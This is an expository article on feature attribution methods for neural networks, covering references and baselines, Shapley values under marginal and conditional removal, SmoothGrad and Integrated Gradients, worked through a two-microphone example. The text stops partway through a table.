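# Feature attribution for neural networks and the assumptions it rests on

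## What feature attribution is and why it needs a comparison

Feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a number for its share of the credit for that output. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing these numbers over the past decade, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the features were ranked identically and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated.

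Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and in particular because they measure them against different things. Much of this disagreement therefore does not mean that one of the methods is wrong. A feature's credit depends on what the input is compared with, so every method makes a comparison, either explicitly or through a default in its formula. If the comparison poorly matches the network's training data, the attributions can mislead, and different methods may mislead in different ways.

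### Networks, scores and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. It passes a list of input numbers through a series of layers and outputs one or more numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to known answers, called targets, on a large set of examples.

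The features are the entries of the input list. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a network that predicts how a critical care patient will fare. The patient's age is one feature, whether they had an earlier illness is another, and the target is the patient's actual outcome.

A classification network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Attribution methods often explain the logit of one class rather than its probability, since the probability can fall just because another class's logit rose.

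The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score rises or falls when that feature alone changes slightly from its current value. The procedure that trains networks already computes similar slopes, so finding the gradient takes about as much computation as one extra pass through the network.

An attribution is a claim about how much of a network's output for a particular input each feature accounts for. A gradient also has one number for each feature, and people often display both as a coloured map over an image, but the numbers in a gradient mean something different.

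### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so a spare dollar would add more in the second investment. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output would respond to a small change in each input. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second contributes 10,000, which reverses the ranking. These contributions already involve a comparison with a person who invested nothing.

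When a function is nonlinear, its slope at an input can be zero even though the feature has changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one feature, x, that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, but the output is still 1 higher than at x = 0, and only x can account for the difference.

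Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that, in general, no single list of numbers with one entry per input feature can satisfy two requirements for piecewise linear functions, which are what ReLU networks compute. The first is that the list stays the same throughout each linear piece, as slopes do. The second is that the list and the input together are enough to recover the output. Even a linear model shows the problem. With n features, it has n weights and a constant, and a list of n numbers cannot hold all n + 1 of them.

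Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function with slopes (1, 3) near the origin and (3, 1) further out. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, measures each feature's contribution relative to a chosen starting point. Starting from (0, 0), it attributes 2.5 of the output to the first feature and 3.5 to the second at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4), although the slopes at both inputs are (3, 1). Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, which it is for someone who wants sensitivities. But it looks right as a measure of contributions, because two thirds of the path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) lies where the second feature has the steeper slope.

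The gap is just as clear in networks trained on data. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a toy model of chaotic weather. The forecasts were nearly perfect. They scored the inputs by their gradients and also by methods that weight the gradient, or something close to it, by the input's value. The correlation between the two sets of signed scores was between −0.08 and 0.02. On this evidence, a sensitivity map is close to noise when read as a map of contributions.

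### One network and two references

The reference, or baseline, is the input or set of inputs that a method compares with the input being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by how people assign blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without that cause.

An example small enough to work by hand shows how much the choice matters. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses much the same one. Let s be a signal someone wants to recover and d a disturbance, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are x1 = s + d and x2 = d. For instance, one microphone might pick up a voice together with the hum of a machine, while another picks up only the hum. A network that computes x1 − x2 recovers the voice exactly. It needs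 x2 even though x2 carries no information about s. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example: a disease may be associated with blood pressure but not with age, yet baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good network uses age to correct for this.

When s = 1 and d = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1) at every input because the network is linear.

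Suppose the reference is (0, 0), where both microphones show their average reading. From there to the actual input, x1 rises by 3 and raises the output by 3, while x2 rises by 2 and lowers the output by 2, so the contributions are (3, −2). Suppose instead that the reference is (2, 2), a moment with the same hum and no voice. Then x1 rises by 1 and x2 doesn't change, so the contributions are (1, 0).

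| Quantity at the input (3, 2) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Contribution compared with (0, 0) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Contribution compared with (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both sets of contributions add up to 1, which is the output at the input minus the output at the reference, as the network gives 0 at (0, 0) and at (2, 2) alike. This property is completeness. If a1, …, an are the attributions, f the network's score, x the input and r the reference, it requires that

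a1 + … + an = f(x) − f(r).

Completeness is also called local accuracy, efficiency or summation to delta. It matters most when someone uses the score as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates insurance premiums, where the parts of an explanation should add up to the amount being explained.

Completeness only checks that the contributions add up correctly, so it cannot determine which reference to use. In the example, a reference (r1, r2) gives the contributions 3 − r1 and r2 − 2, which satisfy completeness for any r1 and r2. With (5, 5) as the reference, the first microphone gets −2 and the second gets 3, so the hum appears to be the whole reason for hearing a voice. A hum of 5 is five standard deviations from its mean, so this reference represents a situation that hardly ever occurs, but the contributions still sum to 1, as completeness requires.

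The difference between (3, −2) and (1, 0) comes from the reference, not the method. Ancona and colleagues proved that integrated gradients, removing features one at a time and three other common methods all give the same attributions on a linear model when they share a zero reference.

Koenen and Wright found that a feature in a trained ReLU network can look important when compared with one reference value and be irrelevant when compared with another. They generated 2,000 cases in which the outcome was a sum of terms, one of them a feature with an average of 2 and a weight of 1. The gradient for that feature was consistently about 1. Its contributions averaged around 2 when they compared the feature with zero, and shifted down when they compared it with its own mean.

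### Inputs the network has never met

Every input slot in a neural network must hold a number, so testing what a feature does means replacing its value with another. A fixed reference supplies one value for each slot. The alternative is a fill-in model (also called a context model or imputer), which is a rule or a learned model that supplies values for the missing features given the ones that stay. If x1 is missing and x2 = 2 stays, a rule that doesn't use x2 would fill in the average, 0, which is called marginal removal. A rule that uses the relationship between the microphones would fill in 2, which is called conditional removal.

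Either way, the result may be an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike any in the training data. For example, keeping x1 = 3 and setting x2 to 0 implies a voice of strength 3, which is three standard deviations above its mean. The network in the example computes x1 − x2 for every input, so it still subtracts correctly. Real networks aren't guaranteed to behave correctly on such inputs, because training constrains them only where there were data.

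Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". When they blacked out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumor, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. A method that scores features by the effect of blacking them out would give harmless tissue credit for the diagnosis.

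Even a reference that looks neutral can fail to match the data. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition because the network's prediction for it is neutral. For the weather system of Higgs and colleagues, the corresponding choice is to set all variables to zero, a state the system never reaches. A misfit is any such mismatch between the data and the assumptions behind a reference or a fill-in model.

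### Three families of methods

Gradient methods use the slopes at the input, or add up slopes between the reference and the input. They assume that these slopes reflect something the network learned from data. Layer-wise decomposition passes the output score back through the network, splitting it at each layer according to a fixed rule. It assumes that the rule is fair and that the rule's implicit reference suits the layer. Perturbation methods remove or replace features, run the network again and record the change in output. They assume that the network's output for the altered input is still meaningful.

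Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report those assumptions along with the attribution map. That is sound advice, but a reported reference can still be a poor one, because whether a reference is good depends on what the attribution is for.

### What people want from an attribution

Feature attribution has had its clearest successes in debugging. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a fault in an image classifier by retraining it with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. Accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The researchers' attribution tool, built for the original classifier, at first marked ordinary features of the class. After up to five rounds of correction against the retrained classifier, the attribution map had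 moved towards the circle. The researchers knew where to look, which they would not with a real fault. But whether the classifier relies on the circle is a clear question about the network itself, and the natural comparison is the same picture without the circle.

Auditing a decision is harder. When a bank's network turns down a loan, the applicant may want to know how they differ from the average applicant or from one who was just approved, and these two references give different answers. An auditor may want to check that gender or race plays no part. Haufe and colleagues warn that a high score on such a feature is not conclusive, since the network may only be using it to remove its influence from other features, as the example network does with the hum.

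In science, an attribution has to support a claim about the world. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) reviews networks that predict the activity of a stretch of DNA, and attribution methods that estimate what each letter contributes. When the high-scoring letters overlap a known motif, a short pattern to which a protein binds, researchers often argue that the network has learned real biology. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) argues that an overlap of 0.06 means little without knowing the overlap an uninformative attribution would reach. Across 268 such proteins, that chance level varied 3.6-fold, purely because of the geometry of the motifs.

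The two microphones show that the best reference can depend on the purpose. An engineer who worries that the second microphone might go dead and read 0 should compare with (0, 0). If that microphone failed, the output would jump from 1 to 3, and the attribution of −2 for x2 is that change with its sign reversed. A scientist who wants to know which microphone carries the voice would do better to compare with (2, 2), which gives the second microphone an attribution of 0.

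## Choosing what stands for a missing feature

The choice of what replaces a missing feature comes before any computation, but many people skip it and use zeros by default. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that zero may be a fair replacement for a missing pixel but makes no sense for a column that codes categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, because 0 is one of the categories.

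### Fixed references

With one fixed reference, a feature whose value equals its reference value gets no credit, because swapping one for the other changes nothing. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) illustrate this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. When the reference is a black image, the black parts of a killer whale score zero, although they are much of what makes it look like a killer whale. When the reference is white, white pixels score zero instead. They also imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. If the reference level is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the network's prediction that the patient is at high risk.

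So attribution against a black image measures only what the lighter pixels add to a dark screen. This works better for white digits on a black background than for most photographs.

Using the average input as the reference shows how a case differs from the average one. (A reference of zeros is the same thing if every column has been rescaled to a mean of 0.) An average reference can hide the importance of features with average values. The average input may also be impossible. For example, a yes/no column might have an average of 0.4, and the average of many photographs is a grey blur.

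Using a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline measures what the fine detail adds. Blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so a smooth patch such as a clear sky tends to get little credit even if the network relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues also try the valid image furthest from the original, which amounts to a harsh negative. Every pixel then differs from its replacement, so no colour is automatically denied credit, but a negative still shows plainly what was in the picture, which makes it a poor stand-in for missing information.

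For DNA, a common reference is a shuffled copy of the sequence. Networks usually represent each letter by four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so an all-zero reference doesn't represent any letter. A shuffled copy keeps the letters in the same proportions but breaks up the motifs, so comparing against it shows the effect of the letters' order but not of their proportions. If the network predicts high activity just because a sequence is rich in G and C, it makes much the same prediction for the shuffled copy, which leaves almost nothing to attribute.

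The reference can also be a contrasting case, such as an approved applicant when explaining why someone else's loan was refused. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest a reference that matches the refused applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get no credit, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. This is useful to the applicant, but not to an auditor checking for age discrimination, because age would get no credit however the network used it.

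### Many references at once

Averaging the attributions over many references removes the blind spot that comes with using any single value. The references can be random noise, but noise rarely looks like data. Sturmfels and colleagues favour drawing them from the training data, which comes from the same source as the inputs the network was built for. The attributions then add up to the output minus the average output over the references, so they explain why this input gets a different output from a typical example. This takes more computation, since the average needs many samples to become stable.

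Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets, using four attribution methods. They replaced the highest-scoring features with noise and measured how far the model's accuracy fell, taking a larger drop as a sign of a better attribution. No reference was best in every case. Uniform noise and the furthest valid input often did little better than a random ranking, while references drawn from the training data generally did well. On photographs, though, Sturmfels and colleagues found that uniform noise was among the best. They also found that the blurred reference did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A reference's score therefore depends partly on how well it matches the test's way of removing features, so I would not rank references by these tests alone.

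### The Shapley value

Even with the reference settled, there are many ways to divide the credit when features work together. The most popular comes from a 1953 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's earnings among its members. The features play the part of the team. Let S be a subset of the n features, and let v(S) be the network's score when only the features in S are present. Adding feature i to S changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of feature i is the average of this change over every order in which the features could arrive:

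ai = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which the features in S, and no others, arrive before i. With two features, each arrives first in half the orders. With three, the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/3 for arriving last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of arriving second.

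Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list the properties that make this formula attractive. The values add up to the whole team's score minus the empty team's, a property called completeness. Two features that always make the same difference get the same value, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If two games are added together, each feature's values in them are added too. Shapley's formula is the only one with all these properties. Computing it exactly requires a score for each of the 2^n subsets, so in practice people estimate it by sampling.

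People often cite this uniqueness as the reason for using Shapley values. But as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, it applies only once v is fixed, and a network doesn't define v by itself, because it can't run on only part of an input.

### Three ways to score a subset

The simplest way to define v(S) is to keep the features in S and take the rest from a single reference. Marginal removal takes the rest from many references, usually training examples, and averages the outputs. Conditional removal also averages, but only over values that are likely given the features in S:

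v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

where E stands for an average over the data and the bar means "given that". Some papers call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold".

The two-microphone example from the previous section, with the network x1 − x2 and the input (3, 2), shows how much these can differ. Suppose also that voice and hum are both normally distributed.

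| How to score a subset | Neither | Only x1 = 3 | Only x2 = 2 | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Marginal removal | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | (3, −2) |
| Conditional removal | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | (1.25, −0.25) |

Under marginal removal, x2 averages 0 whatever x1 is, so keeping only x1 = 3 gives an expected output of 3. Conditional removal averages x2 given that x1 = 3. A reading of 3 on the first microphone is, on average, half voice and half hum, so the expected hum is 1.5 and the expected output is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Knowing only that the hum is 2 tells us nothing about the voice, so the expected output stays at 0.

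If x1 is added first, it raises the expected output by 1.5, and x2 then lowers it by 0.5 because the hum is a little louder than expected. If x2 is added first, the expected output doesn't change, and x1 then raises it by 1. Averaging the two orders gives 1.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2. The hum microphone, x2, which the network subtracts at full strength, therefore gets −2 under one rule and −0.25 under the other. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

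Marginal removal has two versions. One takes all the missing values from the same training example, and the other draws each column separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the choice matters with a model that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the attributions add up to 0.5 under the first version and 0.75 under the second, because half the pairs drawn separately are (0, 1) or (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

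### The case for marginal removal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal removal on causal grounds. A network's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, an experimenter would set it to a value and leave the others alone. Observing a high x1 doesn't isolate its effect if x1 and x2 tend to be high together, because either could be responsible for the output. How the features influence each other in the outside world doesn't matter here, since changing one input to the network doesn't change the others.

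Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who created SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley attributions, defined v by conditional removal and used marginal removal as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that v should instead be defined by marginal removal.

Their main example is a network that outputs x1 and ignores x2, on data where x2 is always a copy of x1. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. Under marginal removal, keeping x2 alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, so x2 gets 0 and x1 gets the full 0.5. Under conditional removal, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so either feature alone raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, even though the network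 ignores x2.

That is consistent with the rule that a feature which makes no difference gets zero, because the rule is about v, and under conditional removal x2 makes a difference to v. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the properties should apply to the network's own function instead. They prove that Shapley values with a single reference are the only attributions that satisfy one such set of properties.

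They also found the problem in real data, using a linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal still gave credit to the other seven. Someone using this method to check that a model ignores a protected feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Conditional removal also depends on a fill-in model, and a crude one can fail badly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the fill-in model uses only training examples that exactly match the kept values, and no value occurs twice in the data, every feature gets the same credit. This happens because keeping any one feature is enough to identify the example being explained.

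### The case for conditional removal

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be the best guess at the output for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, where "wrong" means far from the conditional values. The answer (3, −2) for the microphones is bad by that standard but exactly right by Janzing and colleagues' standard, so we can't choose between the standards by measuring the error.

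In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give arguments for conditional removal that don't assume it is correct. One is that networks with different formulas can behave identically on all real data. When x2 is a copy of x1, for example, networks that output x1, x2 or their average always agree. At the input (1, 1), marginal removal gives these networks attributions of (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) respectively, while conditional removal gives all three (0.25, 0.25).

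They showed why this could matter with a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. The zero is correct as a measure of whether the network uses the sex column, but badly misleading as a measure of whether men and women get different predictions, because other columns can carry the same information.

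A deliberate attack is harder for defenders of marginal removal to dismiss. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic mixtures that marginal removal produces. Such a model uses the protected feature in decisions about real people. The explanation makes the model look fair because much of it comes from inputs that no real person would have.

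Marginal removal can go wrong without any attacker. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 examples with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1% of the examples, the outliers, the first five features read the opposite value from the rest. A detector learned to identify the outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Marginal removal failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal did worse because it mixes examples, and mixing two with different hidden values creates a new outlier. Frye and colleagues knew the exact conditional distribution because they had generated the data, but with real data they would have had to estimate it.

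They also tested what conditional scores measure. They trained a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. The original model's conditional scores closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. This supports the view that conditional scores measure the information in a feature, whether or not the network gets that information from the feature itself.

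### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional removal is better in general. Marginal removal describes the model, and conditional removal also describes the relationships in the data.

For the first purpose, they used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they set the highest-ranked features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal scores. This confirms that marginal scores suit this purpose, but the result was nearly guaranteed because their model is linear. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature moves to the average.

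For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero and so tends to keep only one gene from a group that rise and fall together. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. But marginal scores did about as well when the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional scores had taken six hours to prepare. So someone who wants to learn about the world may do better to change the model than the attribution.

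Another option is to use known causal relationships among the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces "given that x1 is 3" with "given that someone sets x1 to 3". For a linear model whose two features share a cause, this gives the same answer as marginal removal. This applies to the microphones, because the hum reaches both and changing one reading doesn't affect the other. If the features influence each other in both directions, the answer is the same as with conditional removal. If someone wired the second microphone's signal into the first, so that x2 was a cause of x1, the values would be (2, −1). The method needs causal knowledge that people often don't have.

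### Objections to the Shapley value itself

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22, and some of their criticisms apply to both. For example, they consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is missing, the model's average output is 0, so all the features get equal credit. At the input (10, 0.1), each gets 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other.

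They also show that people can't work out from a high score what to do. Suppose the output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x gets a score of 2. Someone with an above-average x and a large positive score might try to raise x further, which would lower the output.

With conditional removal, the scores also depend on which features one lists. Adding a third microphone that records exactly the same hum as the second, without changing the network, lowers the first microphone's score from 1.25 to about 1.17. The two hum microphones get about −0.08 each, for a total of about −0.17 instead of −0.25. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model that predicted deaths from health survey data. Body mass index wasn't in the model, but including it in the explanation gave it credit and reduced the importance of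 the other features.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. An alarm that sounds when either of two sensors fires shows how an irrelevant feature can get credit. Suppose each sensor fires half the time, independently, and right now only the first is firing. That guarantees the alarm, whatever the second sensor does. Yet the second sensor gets a Shapley value of −0.125, because its silence makes an alarm less likely when the state of the first is unknown. Whether this is a mistake depends on what "relevant" means. The values are a reasonable summary of how each reading changes the probability of an alarm, but a poor guide to what set it off.

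### Deriving the reference from the question

Several recent proposals choose the reference to suit the question that the attribution should answer. In medicine, the question is often what makes a scan look diseased. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses a healthy version of the same scan as the reference. Its example is a pressure recording of the oesophagus, in which disease can appear as a missing pressure wave. Attribution against a reference of zeros cannot detect that absence. Scans from other patients are more realistic references, but they differ in anatomy as well as in disease.

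To make the healthy version, they use a network that compresses a scan into a short code and rebuilds the scan from it. They adjust the code step by step until the classifier is confident that the rebuilt scan is normal. They report better attributions than with the usual references on three medical data sets. However, a doctor might not agree that the resulting scan is normal. If the classifier relies on a flaw in the images, the "healthy" version may differ from the original mainly in that flaw. That would be useful for debugging the classifier but misleading as a picture of the disease.

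For general use, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes asking why the model gives this output rather than its average output, which the paper defines as neutral. The references are real training examples whose outputs are close to that average. The average input is generally unsuitable because its output can differ from the average output. For example, if a model squares a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the average input gives 0 but the average output is 1. The whole training set has the right average output, but it mixes examples whose outputs are far above that average with examples whose outputs are far below it.

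Hentschel describes two earlier proposals that also tied the reference to an output. One uses a single constructed point on the boundary between two decisions, which may lie far from any data. The other generates new examples near that boundary, which requires a good model of the data. Using real examples avoids both problems. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same idea to attributions computed from gradients. The idea doesn't make marginal removal safe, as Hentschel acknowledges, because mixing the input with a realistic reference can still produce an unrealistic input.

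In the microphone example, requiring a neutral output also doesn't determine which reference to use. The average output is 0, and the network outputs 0 whenever the two readings are equal, so (0, 0), (2, 2) and (5, 5) are all neutral references, although they give very different attributions. Averaging over the neutral examples in proportion to how often they occur gives (3, −2), the same as ordinary marginal removal. Someone who wants to hold the hum fixed and get (1, 0) has to specify that separately.

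Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that if a model uses only one feature, any method that satisfies completeness and gives zero to unused features must give that feature all the credit. These two requirements therefore exclude the answer that conditional removal gives for the copied feature. They consider the requirements, which most of these methods share, too restrictive, and build attributions from very simple functions instead. In their simplest version, with two features between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly over its whole range. For the network that outputs x1 and ignores x2, this gives x2 a score of 0.5 at every input. The even spread is also a reference distribution, chosen without regard to the data.

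## Attribution from gradients and paths

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images, because the pixels of even a 28 by 28 picture have about 3 × 10^1930 possible orderings (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026, *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*). Gradient methods need far less computation, because one pass back through the network gives the slopes for all the features. The simplest methods need one pass per explanation, and the most demanding one in this section needs about 1,600. But a slope describes the network only at the point where it is computed, so the results depend on which points a method uses.

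### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

To compute a plain gradient, one runs the network on the input x, picks an output score f, and finds the slope for each feature i:

gi = ∂f/∂xi.

Each pixel in a colour picture has three slopes, one for each colour channel, and a common practice is to drop the signs and keep the largest. The signs are hard to interpret in photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball, whose pixels may have negative slopes when the ball is dark on a bright background and positive slopes when it is white on a dark one.

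A plain gradient needs no reference, since it compares the input only with inputs that are almost identical. Ranking features by gradient assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate over the larger input changes people care about. The first section's example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), breaks this assumption because it stops rising at x = 1 and has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, a problem known as saturation.

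Gradient maps of photographs also tend to be speckled. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a picture into a copy that looked the same to a human, and tracked the gradient at a single pixel. The gradient varied a lot, even though the network classified every picture along the way correctly. The researchers suggest that much of the speckle comes from meaningless small-scale wiggles in the network's function.

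SmoothGrad, their remedy, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGradi = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xi (x + noise).

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that the maps looked best when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The method assumes that the network's gradients on noisy copies are informative about the original image.

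SmoothGrad does little about saturation unless the noise is large. At x = 2 in the example, a noisy copy has a nonzero slope only if it falls below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens 2% of the time, so the average slope is about 0.02. Doubling the standard deviation raises the average slope to 0.16, but noise large enough to move inputs out of a flat region may also make them unlike any in the training data.

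The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 pictures and found its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient. They acknowledge that a speckled map might be accurate, because a network could be relying on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would hide that reliance.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value turns sensitivities into estimated contributions:

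ai = xi × ∂f/∂xi.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues explain in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) that multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method therefore implicitly uses zero as its reference, and it assumes that the gradient stays the same between the input and zero. In ReLU networks, it gives the same result as the simplest rule for layer-wise decomposition, which the next section covers.

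Gradient times input also fails under saturation, because any input multiplied by a zero gradient gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when its two inputs both go from 0 to −1. At (−1, −1) an intermediate ReLU has switched off, so both gradients are zero and neither input is credited with the fall. They also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing two particular patterns. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed one of the patterns, although the network needs both.

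Multiplying the gradient by the input often makes the attribution map for an image look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by using slopes from the whole way between a reference r and the input x. It follows the straight line between them, averages each feature's slope along the line, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

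ai = (xi − ri) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (r + t(x − r)) dt.

In the saturation example, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The attributions always satisfy completeness, because adding up slope times movement along a line gives the total change in the function.

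Computers approximate the integral by taking the slopes at m evenly spaced points:

ai ≈ (xi − ri) × (1/m) Σ ∂f/∂xi (r + (k/m)(x − r)), for k = 1, …, m.

With five points in the example, the slopes at 0.4 and 0.8 are 1 and the other three are 0, so the attribution is 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend a check based on completeness, which compares the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(r) and uses more points if the two are far apart. The check can miss errors that cancel, such as when one pixel's score is too high and another's is too low. It also can't detect a bad reference, as the first section showed.

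The method has helped to find faults in networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because a flaw in the network's design kept it from fully combining information about atoms with information about their bonds. In a network that classifies questions, they found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

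Integrated Gradients assumes that the slopes along the straight line from the reference to the input reflect what the network has learned. When the input is a photograph and the reference is black, the points on this line are darkened versions of the photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots an image classifier's output along the line and shows that it rises rapidly, then stays flat for a long stretch. Most of the credit therefore comes from slopes at very dark pictures, which are unlike most photographs the network was trained on.

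### How the reference and the path matter

The straight line is only one path from the reference to the input. For any path, a feature's attribution is a sum over small steps, where each step adds the output's slope with respect to that feature times the change in the feature. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable features alike.

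The model f = x1·x2 shows the effects of the path and the reference separately. Its slope for each feature is the current value of the other. At the input (3, 2), the output is 6.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | f(x) − f(r) |
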